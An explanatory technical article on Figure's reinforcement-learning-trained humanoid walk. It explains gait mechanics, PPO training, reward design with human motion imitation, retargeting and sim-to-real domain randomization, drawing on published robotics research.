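# Figure's natural humanoid walk learned with reinforcement learning

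## What Figure published and what a learned walk is

On 25 March 2025 the robotics company Figure announced that one neural network, trained by trial and error in a computer simulation, made its Figure 02 robots walk much as people do, landing on the heel, pushing off from the toes and swinging the arms in time with the legs. The announcement, *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, is a short web post with videos. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a controller over many attempts to increase a numerical reward. The trained network, which researchers call a policy, turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands.

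Figure builds humanoids, robots with roughly the shape and size of a person, and intends them for general work in factories and homes. Brett Adcock founded the company in 2022 and hired engineers from organisations including Boston Dynamics, Tesla and the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), according to IEEE's *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot*. Jerry Pratt, who had run a walking-robot laboratory at IHMC, became chief technology officer. The company's second model, Figure 02, had a trial of several weeks at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it placed sheet metal parts into fixtures, BMW Group (2024) reported in August. In September, BMW Group (2024) gave the robot's height as about 170 cm, its weight as 70 kg and its load as 20 kg. McKay's *Figure Unveils Second-Generation Humanoid Robot* instead gives a weight of 60 kg, and lists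 a speed of up to 1.2 metres per second. That speed is a launch specification and predates the learned walk.

### The claims and the gaps

Figure says it trained the controller entirely in a physics simulator, which ran thousands of virtual Figure 02s in parallel and gathered years of experience in a few hours. (Popular Science's *Fancy humanoid robot no longer walks like it urgently needs a toilet* says days.) The virtual robots differed in their physical properties and encountered varied terrain, changes in motor behaviour, trips, slips and shoves, and a single network had to learn to control them all. To make the walk look human, Figure rewarded the network for imitating examples of human walking, and also for keeping to a commanded speed, saving power and staying upright. The network then ran on physical robots with no further training, which Figure credits to the variety in the simulation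 and to fast feedback control of the turning force at the joints. One video shows ten robots walking on the same network, with no adjustments for any of them.

Figure's post gives no measurements of the walk, such as speed, energy use or rate of falls. Figure also released no paper and did not publish the code, the network design, the reward weights or the source of the human motion. Outsiders can therefore follow the method in outline but cannot reproduce it, and they have only the videos to judge whether the new controller is better than the old one. Other groups have published the details of similar controllers, which show what is usual in the field but not necessarily what Figure did.

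### Balance on two legs

A gait cycle runs from one landing of a foot to the next landing of the same foot. The foot is in stance while it is on the ground and in swing while it is in the air. Each foot's stance lasts more than half the cycle, so the two stances overlap, and walking alternates between single support on one leg and short periods of double support on both. In a human walk, stance begins with heel strike, when the heel lands in front of the body with the leg nearly straight. The foot rolls flat, the body passes over it, the heel lifts, and stance ends with toe-off, when the toes leave the ground. Each arm swings forward with the opposite leg, which offsets some of the twist that the legs cause in the trunk.

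Robots can go through the same cycle more slowly than people. Singh, Benallegue and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots*, trained a simulated HRP-5P, a humanoid 182 cm tall and weighing over 100 kg, to walk with 0.75 seconds of single support and 0.35 seconds of double support per step. A full cycle of two steps therefore takes 2.2 seconds, about twice as long as a person needs.

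Single support is where the difficulty lies. The body stands briefly on one leg and begins to fall, and the other leg, as ASME's *Walking Before They Run* describes it, swings forward to catch it. How fast the fall develops follows from treating the body as an upside-down pendulum. Griffin, Wiedebach and colleagues (2017), in *Straight-Leg Walking Through Underconstrained Whole-Body Control*, set out the standard equations. If the centre of mass sits at height z and g is the acceleration of gravity, the pendulum has a natural rate ω = √(g/z). The body's horizontal position x and velocity v combine into one quantity, the capture point:

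ξ = x + v/ω

The capture point ξ is the spot on the ground where the foot would have to go for the body to come to rest above it. If the ground pushes back through some other point r, the capture point moves away from r at the speed ω(ξ − r), so the distance between them grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/ω seconds.

For a centre of mass three feet up, 1/ω is about 0.3 seconds. Pratt gave a similar rule of thumb in Scientific American's *The Clumsy Quest to Perfect the Walking Robot*, saying that a person has less than a third of a second to swing a leg into place before a stumble becomes a serious fall. A robot with heavy legs has no more time, and it has to move more mass.

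### The engineered walk

For decades engineers handled this problem by calculating each step in advance. A planner chooses where the next feet will go and at what angle. A simplified model of the robot, commonly a point mass that moves at constant height on a massless leg, then gives a path for the body that keeps the robot balanced over those footsteps. Finally, a whole-body controller solves an optimisation problem many times a second to find the joint movements and ground forces that best follow the plan within the robot's limits. Singh and colleagues point out that this method makes demonstrations safer because the operators know roughly when and where the robot will put its feet.

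It also tends to produce a crouched shuffle. A person's body rises and falls while walking because it vaults over a nearly straight leg. For a pendulum 1 metre high and a stride of 0.75 metres, the body drops about 7 cm between the middle of a step and the change of feet. A robot that must keep its body level has to make up for that drop by bending its knees. Straightening the knee also causes problems. Griffin and colleagues explain that a locked knee can no longer adjust how hard the leg pushes on the ground, and that the equations that convert a desired foot movement into joint movements break down at full extension. Slow walking adds to the crouch because a slow robot often has to bend its legs just to reach the next foothold, according to *Capture Point Trajectories for Reduced Knee Bend using Step Time Optimization* (2017).

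The feet stay flat for a related reason. A robot corrects its balance by shifting pressure under its sole, and when it rises onto its toes it has much less sole to use. Scientific American described the resulting gait in Pratt's laboratory, where Running Man, the IHMC robot that came second in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, walked like an elderly person pushing a walker. Some of the stiffness remains on recent hardware. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, ran Boston Dynamics' own footstep-planning controller on an Atlas humanoid and found that the arms stayed almost fixed to the torso.

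Engineers can get around much of this. Griffin and colleagues, including Pratt, calculated that ignoring the rise and fall of the body displaces the point of support by only 2.7 cm in the example above, an error that an ordinary balance controller can handle. They stopped commanding a fixed body height, left the pitch of the trailing foot free, and got an earlier Atlas to walk with straighter legs and an unscripted toe-off. But this required more rules: a five-state routine for when each leg should bend and straighten, and tests for when the robot could safely go up on its toes.

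Figure's own robots walked in the crouch. *Figure 01 humanoid takes first public steps* (Oitzman, 2023) reported that the company first showed one of them walking in public in October 2023. When Figure 02 followed in 2024, TechRadar's *Sorry, Figure AI, but your robot won't be cool* singled out its walk as the weak point of the launch video, because the legs seemed stuck at a 15-degree bend, the soles were always parallel to the floor, and the arms hardly swung. Figure did not say in its 2025 post what kind of controller had produced that gait. The gait and Pratt's background suggest an engineered controller, but this is an inference.

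Reporters who watched the new videos agreed that the walk had improved but were cautious about how much. TweakTown's *Figure's robots now walk a little less like C-3PO* compared the old and new footage and noted the heel strikes, toe-offs and arm swing, but still found the gait mechanical and the improvement subtle. Popular Science found the stride imperfect but better than a month earlier, most visibly in the heels and lower legs. Live Science's *Watch eerie video of humanoid robot 'army' marching naturally* softened "naturally" to "somewhat naturally" in its text. All of them judged the walk by eye, from videos Figure had chosen.

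Figure's old and new gaits both ran on Figure 02, which favours the company's account. Unless Figure also changed the legs without mentioning it, the difference lies in the controller. Better hardware would otherwise be a plausible explanation. Pratt told Scientific American in the days of Running Man that hardware, rather than computation, held walking robots back, and the MIT engineer Sangbae Kim said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that better motors made RL practical on real robots.

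### The learned walk

A learned controller replaces the planner, the pendulum model and the optimisation with one network. Figure calls its network "end-to-end", which in this field usually means that the network turns sensor readings into commands with no hand-written stage in between.

*GaitSpan* (2026), on a method for teaching humanoids to walk and then run, has a typical list of what such a network receives at each moment:

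- how fast the body is rotating, and the direction of gravity relative to it, which together describe how it is tilting;
- the angle and speed of every joint;
- the velocity at which the robot should be moving;
- the network's own previous output;
- a clock signal that marks the phase of the step.

Out comes a target angle for each joint. A simple formula converts the target into torque, the turning force that the motor applies:

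τ = K_p(q̂ − q) − K_d q̇

Here q̂ is the target angle, q the actual angle and q̇ the speed of the joint. The K_p term acts as a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the K_d term damps the motion. In the system of Singh and colleagues, the network sets new targets 40 times a second, while the spring formula runs 1,000 times a second. They keep the springs soft, so a joint may lag well behind its target. The network learns to use this lag, pressing the foot down by setting a target beyond the floor. The network is small enough to run on the robot. On a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, Zhang and colleagues measured 1.1 milliseconds per decision on the onboard processor, where their rate of 50 decisions a second allows 20 milliseconds. Figure disclosed only that the policy's output passes through a torque loop running at kilohertz rates, and did not say whether the output is angles,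 torques or something else.

Nothing on the *GaitSpan* list comes from a camera. Figure also describes its learned walking as "proprioceptive". Proprioception is the robot's sense of its own joints and body motion, so the controller walks without vision, although TechRadar counts six cameras on the robot. The controller can detect a kerb or a slope only when the robot's foot meets it, and must then recover. It also can't choose a route. In the work of Zhang and colleagues, the commanded velocity comes from either a person with a joystick or separate navigation software that does look ahead. They say that climbing stairs would need a policy with some view of the terrain. Figure trained on "various terrains" but did not say which.

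The training loop is simple to state. In the version of Singh and colleagues, which they ran only in simulation, each virtual robot starts near a standing posture, with small random changes. The policy reads the robot's state and picks an action, the simulator works out what happens next, and a reward function scores the result. This repeats until time runs out, the robot collides with itself, or its pelvis sinks below 60 cm, which counts as a fall. Falling needs no special penalty, since it ends the attempt and with it any chance of further reward. The learning algorithm then looks over the accumulated attempts and shifts the network's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected total

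J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number no greater than one, makes later rewards count for less. The altered policy goes back into the simulator and the cycle begins again. Most of these projects use an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, which limits the size of each change so that one misleading batch of attempts does not ruin a policy that was working.

The number of attempts makes this practical. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) describes a recent training run for a walking policy on another Unitree humanoid, which used 4,096 simulated robots and around 300 million steps at 50 steps a second. That is about 69 days of walking in total, or 24 minutes for each robot. Figure's claim of years in a few hours is larger but plausible, since 4,096 robots simulated at real-time speed would gather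 a year of experience in a little over two hours.

Training favors a particular gait only to the extent that the reward does. Figure says it added human examples for this reason, because without them a policy may learn to move in a way that works but looks nothing like a person. Zhang and colleagues saw a mild case on Atlas, where a policy trained without human motion walked robustly but coordinated its arms and legs less well and rolled less from heel to toe.

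## How rewards and recorded human motion shape the gait

Engineers shape a learned walk mainly through the reward. At each time step t, the policy receives an observation oₜ, outputs an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ. Training searches for the policy parameters θ that maximise J(θ), the expected sum of rewards discounted by γ. The observation covers only part of the full state sₜ, which also includes details such as floor friction.

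The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count in training. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal with γ = 0.99 at 50 decisions a second. At those settings, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8%, so training accounts for the consequences of a badly placed foot but not much more.

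The policy also has to try different actions. During training, it outputs the centre of a bell curve for each joint, and the software draws the joint's target at random from that curve. Robots in similar states therefore do slightly different things, which lets the algorithm find out which actions work better.

### One update, step by step

Figure does not name its learning algorithm. The standard choice for legged robots is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). With the settings of Rudin and colleagues, one round goes like this:

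1. All 4,096 simulated robots run the current policy for 24 steps. This gives 98,304 samples, with each robot contributing just under half a second of movement.
2. A second network, the value function V, predicts how much discounted reward is still to come from each state. The prediction error for one step is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). A positive error means that the step went better than predicted.
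3. The algorithm adds up the errors that follow each action to get the action's advantage, Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …. Setting λ to 0.95 gives less weight to errors further in the future.
4. For each action, the algorithm computes the ratio ρₜ between its probability under the adjusted policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data. It then changes θ to increase the average of min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ), where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits and ε is 0.2.
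5. After five passes through the batch, the algorithm discards it and collects a new one with the adjusted policy.

If one robot pushes off harder with its trailing foot and does better than predicted, the update makes that push more likely. Once the push is 1.2 times as likely as before, raising its probability further gains nothing in this round. For an action that did worse than predicted, lowering its probability below 0.8 times its previous value gains nothing. Because the formula takes the minimum, the full penalty still applies if an update goes the wrong way and makes a bad action more likely.

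Schulman and colleagues tested how much the limit matters by comparing versions of the method on seven simulated movement tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2. It fell to −0.39 with no limit, because the score on one task ended far lower than it began.

A fall ends all future reward, so the actions that led to it get a low advantage. A robot that runs out of time would have kept receiving reward, so Rudin and colleagues add the predicted future reward to its last reward. Treating time-outs differently from falls raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20%.

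### Years of experience in a few hours

At real-time speed, 4,096 simulated robots would gather about 1.9 years of experience in four hours, in line with Figure's claim, and published training runs come close to that rate. Rudin and colleagues ran 1,500 updates, using 147 million steps or 34 days of walking, in under 20 minutes on a single workstation graphics card. At that pace, four hours would give a little over a year. A humanoid has more joints than ANYmal and is slower to simulate, but Figure, which did not disclose its hardware, could have used newer cards or several at once.

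More experience does not automatically produce a better walk. When Rudin and colleagues added robots but kept the batch the same size, performance eventually dropped sharply because each robot contributed too short a stretch of movement to learn from. In *DeepMimic*, a 2018 animation project, a simulated humanoid learned to reproduce a recorded walk from 61 million samples, which is about 23 days of experience rather than years. Fast training is useful mostly because it lets engineers change the reward and try again the same day. They usually need to, since the first reward they try seldom produces the gait they had in mind.

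### What a reward for speed and balance permits

If the reward depends only on moving at the commanded speed and staying upright, a robot can score as well by stamping, shuffling on bent knees or locking its arms to its sides as by walking like a person.

Rewarding a robot only for following movement commands may not produce a walk. Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, began with three reward terms that measured how well the humanoid Digit followed its commanded velocity and orientation. In simulation, the robot learned to jump along on both feet. Their most reliable remedy was an extra reward at each time step in which only one foot touched the ground, with a 0.2-second grace period so that the two stances could overlap. Rudin and colleagues needed a similar term before Cassie, a robot that is little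 more than a pair of legs, would walk in simulation. The four-legged ANYmal trotted without such a term, but it often dragged a leg or carried its body too high or too low until they tuned the reward weights.

The odd solutions can be very good at the task. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to throw a ball at a target. When they rewarded it only for hitting the target, it ran at the target with the ball in its hand and succeeded in 93% of trials. It threw the ball properly when they also rewarded it for imitating a baseball pitch, but succeeded in 75% of trials.

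Engineers can penalise each fault as they notice it, but the penalties can make a gait more robotic. Van Marum and colleagues reward Digit for keeping its body at a consistent height, and Rudin and colleagues penalise vertical movement of ANYmal's body, although a walking person's body rises and falls by several centimetres at every step. In *Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement*, Taylor, Bashkirov and colleagues (2021) trained a small Sony humanoid on recorded human motion, but their reward also favours keeping the sole parallel to the ground whenever it touches, which discourages both heel strike and toe-off. If no reward term concerns the arms directly, while others penalise torque and joint movement, holding the arms still may well incur the smallest penalty.

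### Figure's remedy

Figure rewarded the policy for copying its examples of human motion, which it calls reference trajectories. These are recorded or designed movements fitted to the robot's body. The reward also included terms for speed, power and robustness.

An invented example shows how an imitation term can change which gait wins. Let the reward at each time step be

r = exp(−(speed error/0.25)²) + 0.5·exp(−(joint error/0.5)²) − 0.001·watts

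with the speed error in metres per second and the joint error in radians. The numbers below are made up for illustration and do not describe Figure 02.

| | Shuffle | Human-like gait |
|---|---|---|
| Speed error | 0.05 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Joint error | 0.6 rad | 0.2 rad |
| Power | 250 W | 220 W |
| Speed term | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Power term | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| **Total without imitation** | **0.71** | **0.63** |
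| Imitation term | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| **Total with imitation** | **0.83** | **1.06** |

Without the imitation reward, the shuffle scores higher than the natural walk because it holds its speed more accurately, which outweighs the extra 30 watts it uses. Adding the imitation reward puts the natural walk ahead at any weight above about 0.13, and the formula's weight of 0.5 is well above that.

A larger penalty for power could also rank the human-like gait above the shuffle. At 0.004 per watt, the human-like gait scores slightly higher, but both totals are below zero, so a robot that stands still and uses no power outscores both with a total of about zero.

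Too much weight on imitation can make a robot worse at its task. When Peng and colleagues rewarded their ball-thrower only for copying the pitch, it hit the target in 5% of trials. A walking robot trained that way might move beautifully but fail to match its commanded speed, which is presumably why Figure kept velocity tracking as a separate reward term.

Robustness probably doesn't need a separate reward term. Van Marum and colleagues trained their policy with a 1% chance at each time step of a push of 200 to 800 newtons lasting 20 milliseconds. Because a fall already loses so much reward, these pushes are enough to favour policies that stay up. Figure also trained with simulated shoves, but it mentions "additional reward terms" for robustness in its post without saying what they measure.

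### Tracking a recording

Figure doesn't make clear how it measured the resemblance to a human walk. It says it rewarded the robot for mimicking reference trajectories, which usually means comparing the robot's motion with a recording frame by frame. But it also says that the trajectories establish a "prior" over walking styles, which suggests a different method in which a second network judges the style.

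*DeepMimic* is the standard example of frame-by-frame tracking. Peng and colleagues gave imitation a weight of 0.7 and the task 0.3, and built the imitation reward from four parts:

r_imitation = 0.65·r_pose + 0.10·r_velocity + 0.15·r_hands and feet + 0.10·r_centre of mass

The pose term compares the rotation qⱼ of each joint j with the recorded rotation q̂ⱼ:

r_pose = exp(−2 Σⱼ ‖q̂ⱼ ⊖ qⱼ‖²)

The symbol ⊖ is the angle between the two rotations, in radians. A perfect match earns 1, and the term shrinks towards zero as the errors grow. The other three terms have the same form with different constants. The constant for hands and feet is strict enough that the term drops to 0.20 if all four are 10 cm out of place.

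The method uses a number φ to track which frame of the recording to compare the humanoid with. The policy receives φ, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the recording and then starts again. Each training attempt begins at a random frame, so the humanoid can practise the end of a movement before it has mastered the beginning. An attempt ends early if the humanoid falls. Ending attempts early made a large difference to difficult movements. Without it, the score for a backflip fell from 0.79 to 0.38, out of a maximum of 1. It hardly mattered for walking, where the two scores were 0.98 and 0.97.

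Tracking is very accurate. It specifies the whole body's pose at every moment, including the angle of the foot at landing and the position of the arms, so the policy learns heel strikes and arm swing from the recording. Its weakness is that φ advances at a fixed rate, so the policy can't pause or take an extra step without falling out of sync with the recording. Someone also has to choose which recording applies when the robot turns or changes speed. Peng and colleagues handled turning by scoring the humanoid against five walking and turning clips at once and keeping the highest score. This worked for similar clips, but when they mixed very different movements, the policy could end up learning only some of them.

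### A learned judge of style

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, did away with the clock and the frame-by-frame comparison. Their method, adversarial motion priors, trains a second network called a discriminator to tell human recordings from the policy's own movements. The discriminator D looks at two consecutive moments of a movement, s and s′, and its training minimises

E_human[(D(s, s′) − 1)²] + E_policy[(D(s, s′) + 1)²]

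so that its output moves towards 1 for human motion and −1 for the policy's. The policy then earns a style reward for movements that the discriminator takes for human:

r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D(s, s′) − 1)²]

A discriminator output of 1 earns the full style reward, 0 earns 0.75, and −1 earns nothing. As the policy improves, the discriminator must detect subtler differences, which the policy then has to correct. The total reward weights style and task equally.

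A policy can learn from many clips without anyone choosing which one it should follow. In one *AMP* experiment, Peng and colleagues used 56 clips of walking, jogging and running by eight people, about seven minutes in all. Their simulated humanoid walked at around 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5, without being told when to switch. However, humanoids trained only on walking clips kept walking when commanded to go faster and could not reach the speed, while those trained only on running clips could not go slowly enough. Figure's policy also tracks a commanded velocity, so the range of speeds in its human examples would matter in the same way, but Figure has not disclosed that range.

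This more flexible method copies recorded motion less closely and makes training less predictable. For a single walking clip, the average position error per joint was 3.0 cm with the discriminator and 1.8 cm with *DeepMimic*'s tracking. Given many varied clips, a policy may imitate only a few of them (mode collapse). It can also settle on an easier behavior that looks acceptable. One humanoid that was supposed to learn a front flip shuffled forward and avoided falling. Training was also unstable until Peng and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the discriminator's output from changing too steeply around the human examples.

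Either method could produce the walk in Figure's videos. Tracking seems more likely, partly because Figure trained its later controller, System 0, to track a larger collection of human motion.

### Foot timing and energy

Some groups get an orderly gait with no human recordings at all. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, specify only when each foot should be on the ground. The reward for one foot at phase φ of the cycle is

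r_foot = C_force(φ)·q_force + C_speed(φ)·q_speed

During swing, C_force is −1 and C_speed is 0, so any force on the foot lowers the reward and the robot learns to lift the foot. During stance the two values are swapped, so foot movement is penalized and the robot learns to plant the foot. Both q_force = 1 − exp(−F²/100) and q_speed = 1 − exp(−2v²) range from 0 to 1. A foot that presses on the ground with only 10 newtons during swing receives 63% of the maximum penalty. The coefficients shift gradually near the change from swing to stance, which makes training more stable.

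The gait then depends on how much of the cycle each foot spends swinging and on the offset between the feet. If each foot swings for 40% of the cycle and the feet are half a cycle apart, both feet are on the ground 20% of the time, and the robot walks. If each foot swings for 60% with the same offset, both are in the air 20% of the time, and it runs. With no offset, it hops. Siekmann and colleagues got all of these gaits, as well as skipping, to work on a physical Cassie.

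The reward does not specify joint angles, so the policy can adapt its movement to the ground and the robot's build. But nothing in the reward favors a human-looking walk. The force measurement is the same whether the robot lands on its heel, its toes or a flat foot, and the formula has no term for the arms. Some policies trained for several gaits also walked lopsidedly when commanded to hop, or stuttered, until Siekmann and colleagues added penalties for those faults.

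Energy offers a more general principle, since animals save effort when they move. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested it on the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot. They used the reward

r = −20|v − v*| − v_side² − ω_turn² − 0.04·Σⱼ τⱼq̇ⱼ + 20v*

where v* is the target speed, v_side and ω_turn are unwanted sideways and turning speeds, and the sum multiplies each joint's torque by its speed to give mechanical power. With nothing in the reward about footfalls, the robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9 and bounded at 1.5. Without the power term, it tapped its feet rapidly in a way that could burn out real motors.

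The last term, 20v*, keeps the robot from standing still to save energy. A robot that stands still scores zero, while one that holds a target of 0.9 metres per second scores 18 minus the energy penalty, so moving scores higher as long as the power stays below 450 watts. Even so, the simulated robots first learned to stand still and started moving only later in training. On perfectly flat terrain, all ten attempts ended in tilted, unstable gaits, and Fu and colleagues needed slightly bumpy ground to get natural ones. A single policy trained directly on all speeds learned to walk and trot but never to bound, so they had to teach it from three separate policies.

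How the reward measures power matters for a humanoid. Torque times joint speed is zero when a joint holds still, however hard its motor is working. A bent knee that supports the body therefore adds no penalty under this measure, although the motor heats up and drains the battery. Van Marum and colleagues note that the measure leaves out such losses, which are largest when a robot is standing. A penalty on torque squared, such as the one Rudin and colleagues use, does apply to a crouch. Figure does not say which measure it used.

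The imitation and power terms that Figure combined in its reward can also conflict. The gait that uses the least energy on a given robot depends on its masses and motors, and Fu and colleagues point out that a realistic-looking reference motion may not be efficient for the robot that copies it. Measurements are needed to determine whether a human-like gait saves a humanoid any energy.

### Fitting human motion to a robot

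Both ways of imitating people depend on retargeting, the conversion of human motion into joint angles that a robot of different proportions can follow. The simplest method is to copy the angles. In *DeepMimic*, Peng and colleagues copied them to a simulated Atlas, which weighed 170 kg compared with the original humanoid's 45 kg, and then trained a new policy for it. Atlas reproduced the walk as well as the lighter humanoid had. The new training was necessary because the humanoid's own policies all failed on Atlas.

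Copying an actor's joint angles doesn't guarantee that a robot's feet meet the floor. If the robot's legs are 5 cm longer than the actor's but its pelvis follows the recorded height, the copied motion puts its foot about 5 cm below the floor when the leg is straight. A policy can't reproduce that, so it has to lose some imitation reward or distort the rest of the movement. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) tested the effect of such errors by converting a varied set of motions with several methods, training a policy on each result, and testing the policies with sensor noise, delays and an inaccurate robot model. All of the methods could produce usable policies for a wide range of motions, but learning was much harder when feet sank into the ground, body parts passed through each other, or joint angles jumped suddenly.

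Robots may also lack some of a person's joints. Taylor and colleagues therefore built the conversion into the reward, and compared the directions in which the limbs point instead of positions or joint angles. This removes the effect of limb length. Where a human joint turns about three axes and the robot's only about two, they compare a single direction, with the error

d = arccos(e_robot · e_human)

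where the two vectors are the directions of the limb on the robot and on the person. Body parts with no human counterpart can move however best helps the others to match. The reward also checks whether each foot is on or off the ground when the actor's was, which preserves the rhythm of the steps. Their robot stood 30 cm tall and weighed 1.5 kg, so its success in copying a human walk says more about the method than about balancing a 60 or 70 kg machine.

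The recorded speed also has to be scaled to the robot's size. Animals of similar build but different size tend to use the same gait when they have the same Froude number, v²/(gh), where v is speed, g is gravity and h is hip height. A robot with hips 10% lower than the actor's would therefore match the recorded gait at a speed about 5% lower. If the operator commands the original speed, the imitation and velocity terms reward slightly different motions.

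Researchers are still working on retargeting. *SMR* (2026), for example, is about learning to convert human motion as it streams in. Figure 02 has roughly human proportions, which should make the conversion easier, but Figure did not describe how it converted the motion.

### Copying a walk while surviving a shove

A recording of steady walking contains no stumbles. A robot shoved sideways may have to step wide, cross its legs or throw out an arm, all of which depart from the recorded motion. Siekmann and colleagues argue that one trajectory captures only a small part of the variation a gait needs, so sticking to it can prevent the policy from learning a sturdier walk. Van Marum and colleagues make the same objection to rewards with a fixed clock, because a recovery step has to come when the robot needs it to keep its balance, which may not match the clock.

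Suppose that, under the invented reward, a recovery takes half a second and raises the joint error to 1 radian. At 50 decisions a second and γ = 0.99, the policy loses about 9 points of imitation reward. If it also misses its commanded speed completely for that half-second, the total loss is about 28 points. If it falls, it loses all the reward from then on, worth about 106 points. Recovering therefore earns more reward than falling, even though it looks nothing like the recording.

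This fits what *DeepMimic* found. Its simulated walker withstood a forward push of 240 newtons for 0.2 seconds, enough to change the speed of its 45 kg body by about 1 metre per second, even though Peng and colleagues had never pushed it in training. But they thought freeing the policy from the clock would make its recoveries more natural.

The conflict is worse when training treats a large departure from the reference as a failure. Taylor and colleagues end an attempt as soon as any limb strays too far from its recorded direction. This saves time on hopeless attempts and keeps the style close to the recording, but a wide recovery step can then lose as much future reward as a fall. A discriminator allows more variation in timing because it has no clock, but it still gives low scores to movements unlike any in its recordings. Adding recordings can help. When Peng and colleagues gave the *AMP*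 humanoid clips of people getting up, it learned to get up after a fall and carry on. It also learned to roll as it fell forward, which none of the clips showed.

Standing involves a similar trade-off. Van Marum and colleagues decided against rewarding a standing robot for keeping both feet on the ground, because that would penalise the step that keeps it from falling when pushed. They reward standing no matter which feet are touching the ground, and rely on the other reward terms to encourage stillness. Figure had to make comparable choices when it combined human examples with simulated trips, slips and shoves. It does not say in its post how far the policy could depart from the examples, or whether the examples included any recoveries.

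## How a simulated walk is made to work on a physical robot

A policy that recovers from simulated shoves may still fall over on a physical robot. Figure itself says that training in simulation guarantees success only on the simulated robots. Engineers call the difference between the simulated robot and the physical one the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference between the total reward J that a policy π earns in simulation and in reality:

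performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

No simulator reproduces a robot exactly, so some sim-to-real gap always remains. A policy that tolerates the differences can still perform almost as well on the robot as in simulation.

### Where simulation and hardware differ

Most simulators assume that a motor delivers exactly the commanded torque, with no delay. A real motor drives its joint through gears, which stick, rub, flex and have some play between the teeth, and the electronics add a delay. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), an early project on four-legged robots, named inaccurate motor models and missing delays as major causes of the gap between simulation and reality. For a full-scale sprinting humanoid, *Push the Limit* (2026) simulates delays of up to 20 milliseconds, in which a joint turning at 5 radians per second moves almost 6 degrees. The available torque also varies during a run because it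 falls when the battery's voltage drops.

Foot contact is also difficult to simulate accurately. Many simulators let the foot sink slightly into the floor and calculate the force from the depth. Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Contact-UAN* that raising a simulated Unitree G1 by 2 mm roughly halved the force under its foot, and that pitching it by 2 degrees changed the turning effect of that force by about 45%. A real sole on a real floor may not respond the same way.

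The remaining differences between the simulated and real robots are subtler. Design files give the mass of each link, but manufacturing tolerances make real links differ from the files and between robots of the same model. Wear and heat change each robot over time. Simulators tend to add simple random noise to sensor readings, but real errors can drift and depend on temperature or movement, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out. Figure's policy uses no cameras, which avoids the difficulty of simulating images, but it still needs accurate readings of joint angles and body tilt.

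Training can make these problems worse, because the algorithm increases reward in the simulator by any means available, including means that work only there. For instance, if simulated ankles respond instantly, the policy may come to rely on last-moment corrections that a real motor delivers too late.

### How a small error becomes a fall

The capture point equation shows how quickly such errors matter. With a centre of mass three feet up and steps of half a second, the distance between the capture point and the point of support grows about fivefold during a step, and so does any error in that distance. A foot that lands 1 cm out of place therefore leaves an error of about 5 cm by the end of the step, and the next foot has to land where it cancels most of that. If each landing cancels a share c of the error, the error after n steps is

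eₙ = [5(1 − c)]ⁿ e₀

The error shrinks only if c is above 80%. Suppose the policy cancels 90% in simulation, where the legs swing exactly as commanded. A 1 cm error then halves with every step. On a physical robot with slightly slower hips, the foot might land short and cancel only 70%. The same error then grows by half with every step and passes 11 cm after six steps, or three seconds.

These numbers are invented and leave out the corrections a robot makes through its ankles during a step. But they show why a robot can take several good steps before it falls, and why a modest motor error can make a stable gait unstable. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that feedback amplifies any gap. Each command depends on the robot's current state, which already includes the effects of earlier errors.

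### Training on a distribution of robots

Domain randomization deals with the gap by training the policy on many slightly different robots. Let η stand for one robot's masses, friction, delays and other properties, and let P be the distribution from which the simulator draws them. Training then looks for the policy parameters θ that maximise the average reward over that distribution:

θ* = argmax E_{η∼P}[J(θ, η)]

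Figure did not publish the ranges it drew these properties from. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) lists the ranges for a standard randomized policy for TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg.

| Property | Range in training | Real difference it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of each link | 60–140% of nominal | Errors in the model, added loads |
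| Centre of mass of each link | Up to 3 cm off | Errors in the model |
| Floor friction | 60–140% of nominal | Different floors |
| Rotor inertia at the joint | 60–140% of nominal | Errors in the motor model |
| Extra joint damping | 0–2.9 N·m·s/rad | Friction in the gears |
| Torque per unit of current | 80–120% of nominal | Weak or strong motors |
| Delay before a command acts | 0–10 ms | Computing and communication |
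| Random pushes | Up to 0.5 m/s | Bumps and shoves |

The list varies with the robot. Zhang and colleagues randomized joint friction for Atlas because its ankle linkage tends to stick.

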